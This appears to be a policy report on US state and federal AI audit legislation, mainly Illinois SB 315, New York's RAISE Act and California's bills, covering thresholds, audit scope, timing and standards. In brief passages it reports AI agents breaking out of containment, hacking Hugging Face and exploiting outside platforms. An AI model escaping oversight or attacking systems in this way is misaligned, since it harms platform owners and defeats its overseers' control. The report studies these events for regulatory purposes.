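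A second round of bargaining followed, because a New York governor can demand changes to a bill as a condition of signing it. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul's draft dropped the duty to adopt detailed safety standards, the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm, and a requirement to report security incidents. Axios' source was one unnamed person who knew about the talks. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she used California's law as the base and that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that audits were not among them. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025.

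### Why Illinois kept its clause

The Illinois clause closely resembles the one New York dropped, including the lead auditor's signature. The Illinois clause was weaker in one important respect, since New York's version gave state officials access to an almost unredacted report. But the wording is too similar to explain why New York's clause was dropped in a week and Illinois's passed almost without dissent.

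Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, the Illinois bill, throughout its passage. In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Because two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits supported the Illinois bill, trade associations found it much harder to present the audit requirement as unworkable.

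The rest of the Illinois bill was also less threatening to developers than New York's had been. It borrowed most of its duties from laws that already applied to the same developers in California and New York, so the audit was the main new burden. Its maximum fines were a tenth of New York's, and it did not ban the release of risky models. Legislators also postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028. But delay alone cannot have been enough to keep the audit clause in the bill, because California legislators removed a clause that would have given companies until 2030.

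Amendments addressed some specific doubts. On May 13 the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to Capitol News Illinois. The complaint was fair, because the clause then said little about qualifications. Legislators added requirements for auditors, clarified what an audit should include and wrote protections for confidential information. Daniel Didech, the sponsor in the House, said that legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had also checked whether anyone could do the audits. They found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms, which made him "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

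The Senate approved the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. These margins show broad agreement among legislators, but they are a poor guide to industry opposition. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, before the bill contained an audit clause, even though several trade associations opposed it.

TechNet told an Illinois committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also objected that qualified auditors and agreed standards were lacking, and wanted Illinois to wait and see how the other states' laws worked. In its testimony, NetChoice (2026), another technology trade association, asked legislators to reject the bill or at least remove the audits, warning that the cost would fall hardest on start-ups and smaller companies. That objection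 applies poorly to this bill because its $500 million revenue threshold excludes almost every start-up.

After the vote, the opponents asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) based its case on the practical difficulties of the audits. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (2026) suggested a fallback if Pritzker liked the rest of the bill. He could strike only Section 10(d), the audit clause, through an amendatory veto, which sends a bill back with proposed changes. Pritzker signed the Act on July 6 with the clause in place. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

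The most likely explanation for the result is that OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their positions and the bill contained little else for them to oppose. But one success is weak evidence, and because the company support, lower fines and amendments coincided, nobody can say which was essential.

### California regulates auditors first

In 2026, California focused on rules for AI auditors instead of ordering a class of companies to undergo audits. SB 813 set up a commission to write standards for the auditors, and AB 1405 provided for their registration. This partly addressed the trade associations' complaint that the profession had no agreed rules. If the state wrote the rules first, a later bill could refer to them.

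The two bills depended on each other. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 became law. On July 1, AB 1405 was still on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. SB 813 had passed the Senate 31 to 7 while some details were still being negotiated. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to reserve a seat on the commission for a practising accountant and to let companies reuse suitable audits from other regimes. He also accepted that an audit would be relevant in a lawsuit over harm but would not decide it.

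TechNet also warned that California could end up with two inconsistent auditing schemes. Two bills on companion chatbots, SB 1119 and AB 2023, were moving through the legislature at the same time, and both would have required annual audits under professional standards written by the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more hopeful, arguing that industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly wanted independent evaluation.

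OpenAI endorsed the bills on AI assessors and auditors on September 9, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that month. The bills probably passed more easily than the earlier clauses because they required so little of developers. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an auditor, and it creates no liability merely for falling short of the commission's standards. California therefore put off deciding who must hire an auditor, which was the question that had caused trouble for the earlier clauses.

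### The federal bills and the price of an audit duty

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which contained a stronger audit duty than the Illinois Act. Twice a year, auditors licensed by a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check a developer's compliance and judge whether its safety framework was adequate. They would have access to staff and unredacted records. The Center would receive the results and could refer matters to the Attorney General, publish industry-wide summaries and suspend an auditor's licence.

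In return, the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A company that dislikes following several state laws gains nothing from an additional federal audit duty, but it may accept one if the state laws go. Opponents of state regulation had already sought a moratorium without offering much in return, and by September 2025 Transformer described that proposal as dead, at least for now. They could now offer audits, which also appealed to companies such as OpenAI that already wanted national rules.

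The exchange was less attractive to people who relied on state laws. A freeze could start on the day the Act took effect, while audits could not begin until the Center had written its rules and licensed enough auditors. States could also lose the power to enforce other duties that the federal text did not replace.

Federal and state duties can also work together without a freeze. SB 53 lets California's emergency services office accept a federal rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois does something similar but requires equivalent audits. Under either arrangement, a developer could avoid reporting the same thing twice, and a weaker federal law would not displace the state's.

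By early December 2026 the main federal proposals had moved away from overriding state law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, found that none of three major proposals would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of the proposals, the revised FRONTIER Act, came from Trahan, who had helped write the draft with the freeze.

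| Proposal | Who would do the checking | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors, twice a year | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors, in the version OpenAI partly endorsed in September; a federal regulator | Stronger state laws remain | Not passed |
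| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, whose approval a developer would need before release | Stronger state laws remain | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Stronger state laws remain | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor might still have to rely heavily on what a company had promised to do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act go further than any of the state audit clauses, because they give the government a direct role in testing or approving models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors of these bills no longer offer to give up state laws in exchange for federal audits, but Congress has passed none of the bills, so it is too early to say whether federal audits can become law without that exchange.

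### Are audits the most disputed part of AI law?

Five bills in California and New York lost their audit clauses while the rest of the text went forward. Audits may cause more conflict than anything else in AI law, or legislators may drop these clauses quickly because few people are prepared to fight for them. SB 53 kept the support of Anthropic and of its sponsors, including the campaign group Encode, after its audit clause was removed. Those supporters may have wanted audits, but not enough to stop backing the bill without them.

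The three main frontier bills after SB 1047 allow a comparison with other disputed provisions.

| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audit | Added in July 2025, then cut | Cut in June 2025 | Kept |
| Private lawsuits over violations | Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties | Excluded in June 2025 | Excluded by amendment |
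| Maximum fine | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, when the legislature passed it | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Never included | Kept by the legislature; cut from Hochul's draft | Never included |
| Incident reporting | Narrowed, in some categories, to incidents that cause harm | Cut from Hochul's draft, but the final law includes reporting duties | Kept |
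| Whistleblower protection | Contractors excluded | Cut in June 2025 | Kept |

Liability was arguably more feared than audits, at least in 2024 and 2025. The fight over SB 1047 centred on it, and Wiener then left it out of SB 53. Counting deleted clauses therefore understates the conflict over liability, because drafters who expect to lose on it leave it out of the bill. The SAFE AI Act has revived the idea in Congress by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

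New York legislators had removed the audits from the RAISE Act by June 10, 2025. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts in the state worth more than $250,000 that year. The group also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the act, which appeared more than six million times from late June. The audits were already gone by then, so the advertisements were not aimed at the audit clause. When the legislature removed the audits, it kept the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was dropped only when Hochul intervened.

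Illinois is evidence for the opposite conclusion. NetChoice's fallback request shows unusually clearly that the audits were what it most wanted removed when it had to choose. CCIA also built its case for a veto around them. But audits were the main conflict in Illinois partly because California and New York had already settled many of the others. Large developers already had to publish frameworks and report incidents in other states, so opponents had less reason to fight duties their members could not escape and could be expected to focus on the one major addition.

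Much of the bargaining also took place in private. Bill texts show when a clause was removed, and letters show what an organisation was willing to say publicly, but neither shows who asked for a deletion or what they offered in return. Transformer reported that companies had mostly taken their complaints about SB 53 to Wiener's office instead of the newspapers. In New York, Bores had given leading AI companies a draft about a year before the October 2025 report, and a second one in December 2024, so some of the negotiation took place before the bill was public. The NYU centre may be right that heavy industry influence led New York to drop its audit clause, but the sequence of texts cannot prove it, because a sponsor could also have dropped the clause over worries about cost or traded it to save another.

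Federal override is the strongest rival to audits as the most disputed issue, because its outcome could decide the fate of every other provision. The dispute has drawn in the White House and Congress as well as companies that support audits, such as OpenAI. Political spending is also hard to attribute to any single clause. Meta set up one political fund in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future, with the broader aim, in Transformer's account, of discouraging AI regulation. A company that expects an override has little need to fight audits state by state. A freeze like the one in the June draft, if enacted before 2028, could suspend the Illinois clause before any developer had to hire an auditor under it.

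## Deciding which developers, systems and risks are covered

An audit law needs a rule to decide who must hire an auditor. Drafters have used four main measures: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capabilities, and what the system is used for. Companies can avoid each of these to some extent, and each becomes outdated.

### Compute, revenue, capability and use

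Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes just under 10^26 operations. A major advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists.

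Training compute does not directly measure capability, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. Developers can also stay just below a compute threshold, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The Illinois Act counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A distilled model is arguably a new model rather than a changed version of the large one, so the large model's compute probably would not count toward its total.

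A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. The bill set its threshold at 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His worry is reasonable, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will train larger models. Meanwhile, better training methods allow some of the most capable models to fall below the threshold.

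Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and a revenue threshold exempts start-ups and universities, but revenue has little to do with danger. A laboratory funded by investors may have almost none, and the Illinois test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can pass the threshold months before it is covered. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists several other signs of size: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development, and more than 500 AI staff. Spending and capital raised are better measures than revenue for a laboratory that has not started selling anything.

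Measured capability is closest to what legislators worry about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. A developer that tests its own model has a reason not to look very hard. Testing is also getting more difficult in at least one important area. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer. This matters less for a legal threshold, which only requires ranking models, than for claims about the speed of progress. Lewis also argues that every measure captures something related to capability and not capability itself. That is a bigger problem for a threshold,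 because a model could do badly on the chosen test and still be dangerous.

A drafter could instead cover whichever models are close to the best available, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This keeps up with progress, but a model stops being covered when competitors overtake it, even though it is no safer. Faster progress makes this problem worse, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

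A rule based on use covers any system that makes important decisions, whatever the system's size. It suits harms that depend on context, such as bias in hiring. However, companies can avoid it by describing a tool as advisory, and the list of covered uses becomes outdated as people find new ones. It also works poorly for general-purpose models, because their developers may not know, for example, that a landlord is using a chatbot to screen tenants.

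### Three developers under the Illinois thresholds

Illinois requires a company to hire an auditor only if it exceeds both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Three hypothetical developers show the effect.

| Developer | Compute for its largest model | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | Large frontier developer; must hire an auditor |
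| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Frontier developer; must report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but needs no auditor |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^25 | $9 billion | Not a frontier developer; no duties under the Act |

Cedar would not need an auditor even if its model did as well as Alder's on every test of dangerous capabilities. If Cedar used another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and it would need one.

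Birch's position could change without any new training. If a manufacturer with $2 billion in revenue bought it, the two companies' revenues would be counted together. The revenue of a minority investor of the same size would count only if the investor controlled Birch. If Birch grew on its own, from $60 million in revenue in 2028 to $900 million in 2029, it would qualify in January 2030 and would have to hire an auditor from about the start of April. It could therefore grow rapidly throughout 2029 without an audit.

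The definitions are less clear about a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a firm with $700 million in revenue downloads a free model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly. The original training run counts toward the compute threshold, so the modified model exceeds it. But it is debatable whether the firm has "trained" a frontier model and therefore needs an auditor.

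### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the thresholds

Cedar is hypothetical, but similar cases may exist. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online forum post, quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less" and reports a later clarification on social media that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

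The Illinois Act may still cover Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it trains, or starts to train, even one model above the threshold, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. Kaplan wrote "most", so some models may be larger. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could be among them. If even one is above 10^26, Anthropic will need an auditor in 2028.

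The disclosure does put many of Anthropic's individual models outside the Act. The duties in Section 10, which is what the auditor checks, apply to "frontier models", and the Act defines these by compute alone. For a Claude model below the line, Anthropic does not have to:

- apply a safety framework;
- publish a transparency report when it releases the model;
- send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from using the model internally;
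- report a critical safety incident, although the Act encourages it to.

An auditor could therefore give Anthropic a clean report without examining some of the most capable models it sold that year. However, the Act penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so if it had committed in the framework to testing smaller models too, the Attorney General could argue that skipping those tests was a violation. A developer could reduce this legal risk by leaving smaller models out of its framework.

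A company whose models all fall below the threshold has no duties, no matter how capable they are or how much it earns. The California and New York laws have the same gap.

How a company counts training compute could also matter. If it makes three versions of a model by modifying the same base model, the legal total for each version includes the original run. If each version modifies the one before, the total for the third arguably includes all the earlier modifications too. A company that reported only the training added for each version would understate the total required by the statute. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Illinois requires large developers to file an annual disclosure statement, but the Act's list of contents covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state's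 emergency management agency can ask for more information in the statement and would be wise to include compute.

The disclosure also weakens Sacks's case against a lower threshold. Four days earlier, he had objected that 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times that threshold. He may still be right about small companies, but lawmakers can lower the compute threshold and keep a revenue threshold that exempts them.

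Another option is to measure the model's pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. Both were discussing how to pace AI development, not whom to audit. Unlike compute, loss would reflect better training methods. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

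A legislature will need to revise whatever measure it picks. If the compute needed for the same result halved each year, developers could match a model at the Illinois threshold with a quarter of the compute after two years. From January 2029 the Illinois agency must report annually and may recommend changes to the Act, but it cannot change the threshold. Under the California initiative, a commission could adjust the initiative's compute figure by regulation. That would be quicker than legislation, though companies would lobby the commission instead of the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces.

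### Auditing procedures, models or systems in use

After deciding who is covered, a drafter has to decide what the auditor examines. Suppose the developer of the language model behind the hiring tool from the start of this report follows its safety framework perfectly, and the model shows no bias when a tester swaps the names on applications. The software firm then instructs the model to reward unbroken employment, and the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Many women who took time off to raise children lose their chance of an interview. Neither an audit of the developer's procedures nor a test of its model would detect this.

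| What the auditor examines | What this can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's procedures | Skipped tests, weak security, managers ignoring their own rules | Harm from a bad rule that everyone followed |
| The model | Dangerous knowledge, weak safeguards, biased answers | Harm from added instructions, connected software or careless users; theft of the model |
| The system in use | Unequal results, failures between components, staff who trust the scores too much | Risks inside the developer's laboratory; abilities that this particular use never brings out |

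Aviation has dealt with the same problem for decades. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed how its control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to handle the resulting errors. Inspecting each part separately could easily have missed this. Aerospace auditors therefore test for a fault at the level where it would occur, whether that is a single part or the whole system.

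Auditors have little practice at auditing whole AI systems. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that treated the connections between parts of an AI system as central. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or described a method without applying an existing one. About a third concerned health care and 12 per cent concerned hiring. The review also cites an earlier finding that 57.3 per cent of responsible-AI measures are aimed at the model and only 3 per cent at the full system. These percentages count published methods, so they show where tools exist, not where most harm occurs. They suggest that a law requiring system audits in every sector would demand more than auditors know how to do, and that health care and hiring would be sensible places to start.

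One general-purpose model can be part of millions of products, so nobody could audit every use of it. This is a good reason for frontier laws to concentrate on the developer. CSIS notes that New York's and California's current laws put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. The drawback of the narrower approach is that a frontier audit cannot examine the hospital or employer where someone may get hurt.

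### Catastrophic risk or everyday harm

People disagree about which harms warrant an audit, and this affects what gets audited. Anthropic's federal proposal is an example of the narrow view. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft obtained by Politico would allow models to be blocked only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company could support this threshold for blocking models and still accept audits for a wider range of harms. But Illinois uses almost the same figures to define the risks that its auditors must consider.

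Supporters of a narrow scope can argue that catastrophes are irreversible and that courts cannot compensate for them. They can add that discrimination and consumer law already deal with other harms, and that few people know enough about biological weapons, cybersecurity and employment law to audit all three. A narrow bill also has fewer opponents. Civil-rights groups that want bias audits can reply that people are already losing jobs and loans because of automated decisions, and that these harms are easier to audit.

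The Illinois definition excludes many harms, partly because all the harm must come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident. A hiring model that wrongly rejected 100,000 people would fall outside the definition because they would have suffered no physical injury or property damage.

A high bar can also exclude events that safety specialists take very seriously. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. An audit could do better than incident reporting here, because the safety framework in Illinois must cover risks from internal use,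 including models getting around oversight. An auditor could therefore examine the relevant precautions even if an escape hurt nobody.

The case for auditing everyday harms is strong, but an auditor who had to give an opinion on weapons, suicide and hiring in a single report would probably assess some of them badly. Separate duties make more sense, with developers audited for catastrophic risk and the makers and users of particular systems audited for the harms those systems cause. The risk for civil-rights groups is that legislators may pass the law on frontier developers and never pass the one on everyday harms.

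### Who would have been covered by AB 1018

California's AB 1018 is the clearest attempt to write that other law, and it was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026. The version of April 10, 2025 covered tools derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation. The tools also had to assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people's access to, or the cost or quality of, things such as jobs, housing, health care, education, credit or legal services. The bill required both developers and deployers to use third-party auditors. It set no minimum business size, so it could apply to a business with no employees.

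An industry coalition objected to almost every part of this. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the coalition asked legislators to exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees, focus on systems that "fully replace human decision-making", and accept self-assessments in place of outside audits, partly because of cost. It also argued that the law already prohibits discrimination by software and that human decisions may be just as biased.

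The coalition was right that "assist" is very broad. It cited software that directs callers to the right department of a medical centre, which might well affect access to care without deserving an outside audit. Some of its other examples are weaker. An ordinary appointment calendar does not use machine learning or statistics to produce a score, so it would not meet the first part of the definition as set out in the coalition's letter. The coalition also calls CV searches harmless, but if an employer opens only the first 20 results, the ranking determines who has a chance of the job.

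The coalition's amendments would also have created large gaps. A software firm with 40 staff could score a million job applicants a year and be exempt. An employer could avoid the law by having a manager approve every score, even if she never disagreed with one. It would be better to base the exemption on how many people a system affects, and to judge human involvement by how often staff depart from the system's recommendation.

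The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1018 and also SB 53, which dealt with catastrophic risk, so its objection to AB 1018 was not that auditors should concentrate on catastrophes. Some people want audits for catastrophic risk, others want them for everyday harm as well, and some businesses would prefer to assess themselves in either case.

### Annual, twice-yearly or before release

Illinois requires an audit every year, and the draft Great American AI Act would have required two a year. A law could instead require a check of each model before its release. The right interval depends on how quickly what is being audited changes, and frontier models change very quickly.

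Anthropic released at least seven models in its Opus and Mythos lines between January and early December 2026, not counting the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which had all appeared by May. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and a later model sold as both Mythos and Fable followed. At about one release every seven weeks, seven models could appear between two annual audits, and three or four between audits held twice a year.

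The delay for any one model can be longer than the interval between audits. Suppose an audit covers a calendar year and the auditor takes three months to report. If a developer skips a safety test on a model it releases in early January, the public will learn of it about 15 months later. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would have released about nine more models by then. With audits twice a year, the delay would be about nine months. Either delay would be acceptable for finding out whether managers generally follow their own rules, but too long to protect people from a particular dangerous model.

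A check before release could protect them, but it would delay releases. If each check took four weeks, a developer releasing a model every seven weeks would have one waiting for approval more than half the time. The developer would have a strong incentive to hurry the auditor or to describe a new model as a minor update. Illinois's rules already make such relabeling possible. They require a transparency report at or before the release of a new or "substantially modified" model, but developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

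Checks before release also come too late for models that cause harm while still in the laboratory. In November 2026 the California Governor's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state's new recommendations would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, under baseline standards binding on all AI companies. This would address the timing problem, but applying the same schedule to every company would be excessive. A law could instead require an annual audit of procedures, a model test before the first extensive internal use, and another test before release if the model had changed substantially since. The law itself would have to define a substantial change,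 because a developer in a hurry would have an incentive to define it narrowly.

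## Choosing the standard the auditor applies

An auditor reports whether a company meets a criterion, so the choice of criterion largely determines what an audit can reveal. The four main candidates are the developer's own safety framework, a statutory duty of reasonable care, a technical standard from a standards body, and a standard set by a public commission.

### One weak framework under four standards

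Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has a framework with one rule about biological weapons. Before each release, staff give the model 40 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens. If it answers more than 38 correctly, Alder adds a filter that blocks such questions. The new model answers 36 correctly, and Alder releases it without the filter. Staff ran the test on time, kept the results and reported them truthfully. A biologist might object that the quiz hardly measures whether the model can guide someone through laboratory work, and that 36 out of 40 is an alarming score anyway.

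| Standard | What an auditor of Alder could find | What would escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder's own framework | A skipped test or false record, if there were one; here, nothing | The poor quiz and the high threshold |
| Reasonable care | A careful developer would have tested practical help and added a filter | Bad practice that the whole industry shares |
| Technical standard | Alder did not use the prescribed kind of test | Dangers that emerged after experts wrote the standard |
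| Public commission's standard | The risk exceeds what the commission accepts | Dangers that the commission lacks the expertise or political support to address |

Alder would pass the Illinois audit. The law firm Akerman thinks the Illinois Act may prove highly consequential because it is "intentionally modest". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also defends the Act's modesty, arguing that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. An auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises does not have to settle that disagreement, but this leaves the developer to settle it alone in its own framework.

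The NYU centre found another weakness in this approach. Some published frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check because the company cannot break them. Illinois fines developers that violate their own frameworks, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may". A legislature could prevent much of this vagueness by requiring a framework to name the tests, state the result that triggers each safeguard and identify who decides. Alder's quiz would still satisfy that rule, but outsiders could see how weak the quiz was.

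A duty of reasonable care would let the auditor criticise the developer's safety framework itself, but it is hard to say how much risk is reasonable. In her testimony to Illinois legislators, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, NetChoice's vice president Bos (2026) asked whether a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01 per cent. She was attacking a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. The bill's section on frameworks contains no such ban, but her question is a good one for any law that has one, as the New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act did.

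American negligence law has a well-known formula for this, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion, a probability of 0.1 per cent justifies spending up to $1 million on prevention, and a probability of 0.01 per cent justifies up to $100,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether Alder needed a $500,000 safeguard. Courts can cope with this because they hear both sides of a single case, usually after something has gone wrong. An auditor would have to make the same judgement about dozens of safeguards every year. Reasonable care therefore makes more sense as a duty for courts to enforce, with auditors supplying the facts.

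Technical standards are more predictable. Auditors can already use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023. Certification shows that a company has an organised way to identify and handle risks, but the standard sets no limit on how much help a frontier developer's model may give with a pathogen. A standard that did would need to specify the test, and the reliability of such tests is in doubt.

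The standard would also need frequent revision. In early 2023, many people assumed that models that only produced text could not carry out long projects. Programs such as AutoGPT then linked several copies of a model to pursue plans with many steps. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that no internal audit had tested for this in advance. They conclude that writing fixed auditing standards is harmful, because inconsistent and outdated standards multiply and people ignore them. They want a standing board that keeps revising the methods. They also want audits to cover the development process as well as the finished model, since tampering with training data may be impossible to detect afterwards.

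The case for revision is strong, but the claim of harm goes too far. An auditor applying even an old standard would probably have caught Alder's quiz. A standing board also has drawbacks. Manheim and colleagues themselves cite drug regulation as a warning that companies can capture the bodies that regulate them. If a board revises its standard in June, a developer that released a model in May also needs to know which version the auditor will apply. A law can settle this by requiring auditors to use the version in force on the release date.

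### When a developer changes its own framework

A developer that writes its own standard can also rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision. A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may simply let less careful ones take the lead. But if Anthropic kept going in circumstances where it had once promised to stop, an auditor who checked only the new text would find no breach.

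The Illinois Act deals with such changes through disclosure. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied to Anthropic in February, an auditor could have checked that the company published both on time. She could also have measured its conduct in January against the old promises and its conduct in March against the new ones. But she would have had no grounds to object to the removal itself, because the Act sets no test for a good justification.

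The 30 days also leave a gap in which a developer could weaken a rule on June 1, release a model on June 2 that the old rule would have stopped, and tell the public on July 1. The Attorney General might argue that the published version still applied on June 2, since the Act requires developers to publish the framework they comply with, but the text does not settle this. A better clause would delay any weakening until after publication and require the auditor to report every weakening. It should not make all changes difficult, because companies need to replace useless tests and would promise less if they could never withdraw a promise.

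### Do "generally accepted auditing standards" exist?

Opponents of the Illinois clause focused on the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bos argued that "companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist", yet they could face penalties of up to $3 million for not complying. She said the problem was worse than a young market needing time, because the bill gave nobody the task of developing a method. After the Act passed, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) similarly wrote in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

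This objection does not distinguish rules for the company from rules for the auditor. In finance, accounting standards govern how a company reports its debts, while auditing standards govern how the auditor plans the work, gathers evidence, documents it and reports. The Illinois phrase is about the auditor's work, and rules for that work do exist outside financial statements. The American accountants' institute has standards for examining whether an organisation complied with specified requirements, and the international standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance on many subjects besides company accounts. An accounting firm could use either to check whether Alder ran its quiz before each release.

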